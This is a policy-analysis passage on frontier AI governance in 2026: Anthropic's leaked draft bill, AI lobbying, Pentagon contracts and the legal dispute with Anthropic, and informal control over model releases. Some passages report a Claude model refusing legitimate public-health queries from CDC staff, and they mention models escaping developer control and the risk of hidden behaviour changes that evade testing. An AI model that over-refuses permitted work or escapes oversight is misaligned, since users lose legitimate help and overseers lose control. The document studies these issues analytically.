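On 16 October, a month after Amodei's essay, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

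Under the draft, the government could block the release or use of a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. 陈 notes that no publicly disclosed AI accident has met this standard. The procedure would run as follows:

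1. An outside evaluator that has registered with the Commerce Department finds an imminent risk and reports it to the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The developer may pay the evaluator, provided that the fee does not depend on the result.
2. The department asks a federal court in Washington to block the model. It has to make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator has said.
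3. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and has to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
4. If the department persuades the judge, the court orders the developer to hold the model back or withdraw it.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other federal agency or official could suspend a model under the draft bill. The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In return, developers would have to maintain a safety framework, publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days.

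Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. That bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, which a largely favourable section-by-section review, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, described as the best-drafted federal AI bill to date. Defenders of state law worried about a provision in the discussion draft that, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development.

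The fullest comparison comes from Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*:

| | Anthropic's draft, as leaked in October 2026 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required, but they certify themselves | Required, with standards and licensing |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Only by the court procedure above | Considerably easier, in Hashim's judgement |
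| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Overrides the same laws |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Removed from legislatures and courts | Not specifically removed |
| Child safety laws | Left in place | Left in place |
| Security at AI companies, escaped models and automated research | Stronger provisions | Weaker provisions |

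Hashim concluded that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than if Congress did nothing. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft required the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least demanding audits.

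The draft was also hard to update. Because it overrode state laws and never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counted as a safe model, only Congress could strengthen the rules. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view of Congress. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello.

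### The company's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino wrote that policymakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. He added that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to put into legislative language.

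Cimino conceded the most on state law. He said Anthropic would rewrite the override to make clear that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also defended the principle of overriding state law, citing federal control of nuclear safety, and noted that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit state or federal regulation.

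The draft's override of state laws was the part hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier statements. In June 2025 Amodei had opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI rules in a New York Times essay, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* recounts. A year later Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). The company could argue that its draft met this condition, but the draft would have replaced state laws with a standard weaker in important respects than a bill already before Congress, so the condition cannot have been very demanding.

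Cimino defended the court procedure as a guard against abuse and compared it to urgent action on workplace or chemical hazards. The comparison helps his critics because, as Mowshowitz points out, American workplace safety law lets the government obtain a temporary restraining order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz wants the same for AI, so that a developer would have to take the model down at once but could quickly challenge the order in court. That would preserve judicial review, which is the best part of Anthropic's argument, while avoiding the risk that a model spreads or escapes during the hearing.

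Cimino also wrote that the draft left the government's other national security powers and export controls intact. Yet the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. Both can be true only if an export control that forces a developer to withdraw a model does not count as suspending it. This mattered to Anthropic because the government had used export controls to force it to withdraw two models a few months earlier.

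Finally, Cimino said the harm thresholds came directly from California law. The figures do match those in SB 53, but that law uses them to define the catastrophic risks a developer has to plan for and report on, so a high threshold means less paperwork for moderate dangers. Anthropic's draft would use the same figures to decide when the government could intervene, and would also require the danger to be imminent. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

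Hashim's explanation is that Anthropic wants protection after a "capricious executive branch" singled it out. That explanation fits the text well, since most of the disputed provisions restrict officials. It also makes the episode hard to classify, because a firm that lobbies to limit arbitrary power over itself may benefit everyone, but this draft would also have limited careful uses of that power.

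The draft is not yet a case of regulatory capture, because Congress has not passed it and there is no policy outcome to judge. By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, the bill that critics preferred, so that it would not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). However, the revised bill set no binding federal safety standards.

### What Amodei proposed next

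In November Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier of AI as a whole. The last two go much further than the October draft, which dealt mainly with individual models that posed an imminent danger. He called it an early outline and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. He still opposed a general pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

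EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* summarises Amodei's 7 December account of the leaked draft. He said some congressional offices had asked for wording that reflected Anthropic's approach, but his team exceeded its instructions and produced a complete document with an override of state law that was too broad. He also said that he had not read the text and that the company's position on regulation had not changed. He plans to take part in state and federal lobbying personally.

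This differs in emphasis from the spokesperson's October statement, which presented the draft as the company's considered policy. Amodei and Cimino agree, however, that congressional offices asked for the text. If they are right, the episode also supports the view that companies supply expertise that legislators lack. A small congressional staff that needs a technical bill quickly will probably turn to whoever can write one, and the first complete text gives its author an advantage even if everyone expects to amend it.

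Amodei's ignorance of the draft matters because legislators received a document from the federal affairs team, while a chief executive's speeches and essays receive most of the public attention. Anyone comparing a company's words with its conduct should therefore give more weight to the text it gives legislators than to its chief executive's public statements.

### Lobbyists, election money and the revolving door

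The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held about AI that year were with industry. The newer developers spent little at first, but their spending grew quickly. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025, the last full year on record, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million. Meta spent more than $26 million on all its federal lobbying that year, only part of which concerned AI.

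Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting $65 million into its own election groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave Public First Action less than half the amount that Leading the Future had in commitments at its launch.

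The size of these sums does not show how much they influenced policy. Money can affect policy without deciding an election, because legislators may avoid a subject that could bring a well-funded campaign against them. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that when Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those it considered hostile to technology, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

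Leading the Future made the threat of campaign spending specific by choosing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. To show that such spending changed a law, a researcher would need evidence that legislators dropped or weakened a bill after seeing the spending, and that they would not have done so otherwise. New York weakened the RAISE Act a few weeks after the group announced its campaign against Bores, but many companies were also lobbying the governor directly, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the campaign caused the change.

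People move between governments and AI companies. Michael Kratsios left Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, and became President Trump's science adviser. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who as British prime minister hosted the first international AI safety summit, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic.

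People who move between government and the AI industry bring knowledge as well as influence, and a government that refused to hire anyone from the industry would have few experts to choose from. It is more worrying when a former official lobbies on rules that affect their new employer. Wei and colleagues' interviewees twice mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister known for criticising the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

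Companies can also place people in government by funding posts for technical staff in congressional offices. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. The experts may know which proposals would not work, or they may share the assumptions of the industry that funds their posts, and the effect on a bill could look the same in either case.

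### Where developers disagree

Developers sometimes use their influence to seek different outcomes. They split over SB 1047, and money from Anthropic and from OpenAI's president went to opposing sides in the midterms. A company's allies also sometimes disagree with it. Bores, whom Leading the Future had campaigned against, was among the critics of Anthropic's leaked draft.

Rivalry between AI companies helps legislators check what they are told, since each company has a reason to point out what another has left out. This check works least well where rivals want the same thing. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in 2025, and Anthropic's 2026 draft would have overridden several of them, although the two companies disagreed about what should replace them. Both would find one national rule easier to follow than many state ones, but the benefit to the public depends on how strong that rule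 is. Legislators therefore most need independent advice where competing developers agree. Critics also argue that strict rules can protect large developers from smaller ones.

### Reducing the influence of industry

Wei and colleagues most emphasize expertise that does not depend on companies. They want governments and civil society groups to have enough money and technical staff to check what developers tell them. They also want universities, think tanks and auditors to have independent funding and access to computing power. This addresses the two mechanisms that are hardest to regulate directly. No law can stop a company from suggesting which problems matter, but an office with its own engineers can notice what the company left out and draft its own bill.

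They also recommend earlier access for groups outside industry. An interviewee from a European think tank said the most important stage may be before a proposal exists on paper, because the first draft determines the law's shape. Tran and colleagues' findings support this. Universities and civil society groups already bring more evidence to formal comments than businesses do, so inviting more comments would probably add little. Anthropic's draft reached a few congressional offices in confidence. Outsiders could respond only because somebody leaked it, and they found serious faults within a weekend. If legislators had to publish any bill text that a company gave them, outsiders could scrutinize it without relying on a leak.

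The proposed remedies for the revolving door are stricter limits on what officials can do after leaving government, and ethics offices that understand AI companies well enough to recognise a conflict of interest. But stricter limits also make it harder for governments to recruit people who know the technology. Wei and colleagues also suggest improving regulators' pay and conditions so that they stay.

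Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules could curb industry influence on their own, and one thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings with legislators would help only slightly. Restrictions on political spending may also face legal barriers in the United States. Many interviewees thought targeted rules could do little about cultural influence, such as some politicians' wish to be close to admired executives. Wei and colleagues suggest recruiting policymakers from more varied backgrounds and making them aware of this influence so that they can at least be on guard against it.

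## Government contracts with the companies being overseen

Frontier developers advise and lobby legislators, and they also sell to other parts of government. On 14 July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) said it wanted to use the companies' technology and talent to build "agentic" workflows, in which AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

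Government contracts with AI developers could weaken oversight in two ways. A government that relies on a company's models may be reluctant to regulate it strictly, and a company that wants government business may give up safeguards that the government dislikes. The Pentagon agreements offer evidence on both, because journalists sued for the contract documents and one supplier ended up in court against the Pentagon.

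### From prototype to dependence

The Pentagon used prototype agreements, which Congress has exempted from most procurement rules to attract companies that do not normally sell to the military. The supplier builds a trial version and can negotiate matters such as data and intellectual property, which standard clauses settle in ordinary contracts. If the Pentagon chose the supplier competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can buy the finished product from the same company without another competition. This follow-on work is often worth far more than the prototype.

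The $200 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it announced OpenAI's agreement. Developers that were raising billions from investors hardly needed the money, but the agreements gave them access to one of the world's largest customers.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept, an investigative news site, obtained through its lawsuit. The government had heavily redacted many of them. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". All four agreements also provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

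The companies were also supposed to forecast the risks of their own future models. "Frontier AI labs have advanced risk forecasting tradecraft", according to a contract passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces from Biddle's article. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the claim dubious. Asking a product's maker what could go wrong is sensible, but a buyer without its own experts then learns about the dangers mainly from a seller that wants further sales.

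Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the papers include an updated version of OpenAI's agreement, which calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Developers train models to refuse some requests, and the Pentagon wanted one that rarely would. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded agreement with the same version number.

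OpenAI says the text was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it. The Intercept had requested only final documents, however, and nothing marked this one as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause, but even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed it.

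A customer can reasonably want a low refusal rate. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and Anthropic had to arrange more suitable access. But refusals are among the few safeguards that still work after a developer has handed over a model. If a customer can negotiate fewer of them in an unpublished contract, the public may have a false idea of how the developer's models behave.

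Moving from prototype to classified work takes longer, because the supplier needs security clearances and the government has to approve the systems that run the model. Anthropic was the first to do so. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and a special version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In August 2025 it announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

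Mowshowitz wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that in early March 2026, Claude was still the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI and xAI had signed agreements for classified use, but their models were not ready.

Replacing a model in this position costs much more than a new licence. Other contractors had built Claude into their own products, so they would have to change and retest their software. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and a rival's model needs the same testing. Staff also have to learn where the new model makes mistakes. Until a replacement is ready, the supplier has bargaining power, because the customer will accept a term it dislikes if switching would be worse.

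### Does a safety framework win contracts?

No selection criterion or official statement made public so far appears to cite a safety framework as a reason for the July 2025 awards. The CDAO came closest in its notice, where it praised frontier companies in general terms for leading the development of the most advanced models, for their research, and for efforts to address the benefits and risks of AI. In the contract passage about risk forecasting, safety expertise is also something the companies can sell. When DefenseScoop asked how the Pentagon would test the models, an official referred to "risk management practices". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, thought the official should have talked about testing.

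Developers with stronger safety frameworks did not do better, as they should have if frameworks worked as credentials. xAI got the same contract ceiling as Anthropic, although it had published only a draft framework. Its award also came soon after its chatbot, Grok, produced a series of racist and antisemitic comments, as Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. A good framework may have reassured some officials, but a weak safety record did not rule a company out. Suppliers did demonstrably need security approvals.

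Shared staff and joint testing could also help a company win work, regardless of its framework. In June 2025, for example, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. The prototype agreements also create such ties. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher whom Biddle quotes, was struck that company engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department. A company whose engineers already know the military's systems has an advantage in winning follow-on work. These ties explain less about the original awards, since all four companies got the same information-sharing provision and there is no public evidence that Weil's appointment influenced the CDAO.

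The simplest explanation is that the Pentagon wanted the best models. The four companies were among the leading American developers, and later events fit this explanation. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting where he threatened to punish Anthropic. Weeks after he carried out the threat, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. The Pentagon could test this explanation by publishing how it scored the original bids, including those it rejected.

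### Britain's memoranda

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promotes the use of AI in public services and encourages AI developers to invest in the country. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These are statements of intent on subjects such as AI in public services, investment in Britain and security research. The department also runs the AI Security Institute, which tests the three companies' models.

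The memoranda are not legally binding and, unlike the Pentagon agreements, do not commit the government to buy anything. They can still lead to a purchase. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that the department had chosen it to help build an assistant for the government's website, and said this work built on the memorandum.

The institute had tested these companies' models before the memoranda, so the testing ties preceded the commercial cooperation. That order is consistent with working relationships helping companies win business. It is equally consistent with the leading-model explanation, because the institute concentrates on leading developers and a government looking for AI suppliers will consider the same companies.

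A clear advantage of the British arrangement is that the institute employs its own technical staff, so the government has a source of information about the models besides the seller. But a minister who has just announced a partnership with a company would be embarrassed if the institute found that company's model dangerous. Nobody has shown that this conflict of interest has changed a test result, but the institute would be better protected if its director could publish findings without the approval of the people who negotiate the partnerships.

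### Two restrictions Anthropic would not drop

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned usage restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid a customer from using a developer's model in certain ways. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The prohibitions depended on the Pentagon's compliance, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

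In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, an AI platform for the department's more than 3 million staff and contractors. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's contracts for AI services.

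Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

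Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon was "safety theater". The disagreement was largely about who sets the limits on how the Pentagon uses the models. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses and relied on existing law and technical safeguards, whereas Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid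 two uses even where the law allowed them.

### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees, rather than Anthropic's unelected executives, should decide how to fight, within limits set by Congress and the courts. According to MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote in April that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

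The restrictions also raised a practical worry that an officer in the middle of an operation might not have time to phone the company for an exception. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation, which the department took as a sign that the company might one day interfere.

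The Pentagon's remaining argument was about trust. Because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, the department feared that Anthropic might secretly change a future version's behaviour to suit its own moral views, and that tests would miss the change. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that the August ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, is sympathetic to the administration, but the point doesn't depend on politics. While Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks, Anthropic's terms limited everything the military could do with such models there, which brought a private company's contract close to being government policy.

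Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The company said it had never objected to any particular military operation, and Amodei confirmed that this included the one that had prompted the question to the contractor. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

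Anthropic's argument about the risk of sabotage was much stronger than the government's. It submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Each update is a new model that the Pentagon can test and decline to install. The department had given Anthropic high security clearances while the same two restrictions were in force. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

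The Pentagon's strongest arguments support refusing to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and nobody disputed that it could refuse. Those arguments are much weaker as reasons for treating the company as a potential saboteur.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One, from 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

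| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 2010 law on defence procurement | 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon, by 2–1 |
| Freedom of speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The secretary stayed within constitutional limits |
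| Practical result | Rejected the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the 2010-law designation | Let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work on them |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had no articulable basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model. Michael wrote the official justification, a four-page memorandum, after Hegseth had announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, a claim the government later dropped. Officials also failed to show that they had considered less drastic measures, as the statute requires. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

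Lin concluded that the real motive was to make an example of a company that had publicly criticised the administration. The timing and the officials' words support that conclusion. The memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had risen. But Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep Claude, so it could still end its contracts and choose other suppliers by lawful means.

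The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military AI supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority considered balancing the risks of a new technology to be the secretary's responsibility.

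Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said, "I don't see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The different definitions explain part of the conflict between the two rulings. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution, so a clearer statute would not have removed the conflict entirely.

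On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

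### The move to other suppliers

The Pentagon needed months to replace Anthropic's products, although it could punish the company in a day. It kept using Claude during the war with Iran, reportedly in systems that helped identify targets. In early March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 10 September, just after that period ended, Michael said about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off Anthropic and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

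Michael said military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. He was a party to the dispute, so his review of the replacements is not independent. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform's missing features, so that comparison isn't a fair test either.

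The military had been through something similar with Project Maven, a programme that uses AI to identify objects in images. Google worked on it first, but after employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew the contract. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) cites this as an example of tension between a company's staff and its management over military work. Other companies, including Palantir, took over, and by 2026 Palantir's Maven system relied on Claude. Michael said in September that the system had switched to other models months earlier. Maven continued both after Google chose to leave and after the government forced out Anthropic, which makes Claude.

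Anthropic lost business, but how much is hard to measure. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the government's actions, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its Pentagon-related revenue and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. Yet its projected annual revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in early March, according to a Financial Times report that Poulson cites. Those figures cover only the first days of the dispute, and Lin blocked most of the measures later that month. Still, they suggest that Anthropic could afford to lose this customer, though a smaller supplier with mostly military business probably could not.

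The case shows that a government buyer can penalise a supplier for restricting how its product is used, and that rivals can take the work, but it does not show that buyers usually do this. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for about two years, until particular officials demanded new terms and the argument became public. If Lin is right about the motive, a supplier that refused quietly might have lost the contract without being labelled a national security risk.

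Anthropic's refusal is also some of the best evidence that a developer's stated limits can restrain it. The company gave up valuable Pentagon work to keep two of its limits, although it had already agreed to drop most of the others. But the refusal may not have changed what the military does, because other developers accepted the Pentagon's terms. This is not regulatory capture, since the pressure came from the government.

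Employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google saw a danger to themselves and filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did technology trade associations. The dispute's effect on other suppliers may matter more than its effect on Anthropic. A developer that has watched the dispute may decide not to ask for restrictions at all, and that decision would not appear in any court record or news report.

### Buying AI without losing oversight

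The dispute shows why the people who buy AI should not also judge its risks. Michael negotiated the contract with Anthropic and then wrote the risk assessment that justified excluding the company. The Pentagon's regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said a reorganisation had moved the work to his office, but Lin found that nobody had changed the rule. An official outside the negotiations might have noticed that the memorandum misdescribed how Claude works, and would have had less reason to mistake hard bargaining for a threat.

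The same separation matters for public bodies that test or restrict models. If their staff also negotiate purchases, a company can't tell whether an unfavourable finding reflects a real danger or a disagreement about terms, and the public may wonder whether a favourable finding was part of a deal. When the Commerce Department later used export controls against Anthropic's models, the earlier dispute made the official reasons harder to trust.

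Separation makes staffing harder. A military buyer needs its own testers, because it uses models in ways that a civilian institute may not understand, and governments already struggle to hire enough skilled people. The two offices could share technical staff and test results as long as different officials made the final decisions. Without enough public experts, the industry tends to take over the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that industry leaders are taking a larger role in acquiring, testing and overseeing military technologies in which they have a financial stake.

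Governments should also publish more of the terms they agree to. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, argues that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI. In the university's *The Pentagon’s AI Contracts* (2026), she calls this "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits subjects such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract can change after a few emails, without the public debate that a statute goes through before it takes effect. The Intercept had to sue to see the 2025 agreements, and the government then gave contradictory answers about which version of OpenAI's agreement it had signed.

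Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon had deleted public records of about $200 million in AI surveillance contracts. An official cited national security exceptions in the procurement rules. Such exceptions make sense for the details of an operation or a weakness in a military network, but they are much harder to justify for a clause on permitted uses, the criteria for choosing a supplier, or a request that a model refuse less often. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued publicly for weeks about two clauses on permitted uses, and nobody has shown that this endangered an operation.

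The Pentagon has since focused mainly on having several suppliers. Michael said relying on any single model had been a mistake because the leading developer may change from month to month. By May 2026 the department had signed agreements with seven companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google and OpenAI, to avoid what it called "AI vendor lock", according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. On 31 August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil alongside Google's Gemini, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Claude had been on the original list, but the dispute ended those plans.

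A government with several suppliers can more easily regulate one of them strictly, reject an unsafe model or demand better terms, because it has less reason to fear that its own systems will stop working. But it has to test and clear the alternatives before it needs them, and design software that does not depend on one company's model. This costs more than using a single supplier, but the slow move away from Claude suggests that the extra cost is worth it.

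However, competition among suppliers also weakens the limits that developers set for themselves, because a buyer can move its work to whichever company asks for the fewest restrictions. If every supplier has to accept "any lawful use", having more suppliers does nothing to prevent lawful but dangerous uses. Congress could instead write limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. Those limits would apply whichever model the military used, and would address the Pentagon's objection that a private company should not set them.

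## Informal government control over model releases

The US government could shut Claude out of military work because it was a customer. In June 2026 it also began to influence which models the public could use, although Congress had passed no law giving it that power. This is informal licensing, in which officials control model releases through requests, pressure or powers taken from other fields, without a statute that sets criteria and a way to appeal.

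A voluntary arrangement becomes compulsory in practice when refusing would cost a company more than agreeing. Suppose officials ask a developer to delay a release. Let d be the cost of the delay, q the chance that officials would answer a refusal by using some other power against the company, and L the loss if they did. The developer gives way if

d < q × L

If the delay costs 12 and retaliation would cost 100, the developer gives way once it puts the chance of retaliation above 12%. Officials do not have to threaten anyone, because using a power once, in public, against one company can raise every other developer's estimate of that chance. If the developer agrees, a court has no order to review. But a developer may also agree because it shares the officials' concern or wants their goodwill, so agreement alone is weak evidence of pressure. The company's plans before officials asked are better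 evidence.

### The summer of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump's executive order of 2 June was largely a response to it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* sets out the procedure for new models:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building falls under the order.
2. The National Security Agency runs classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
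3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it chooses together with the government.

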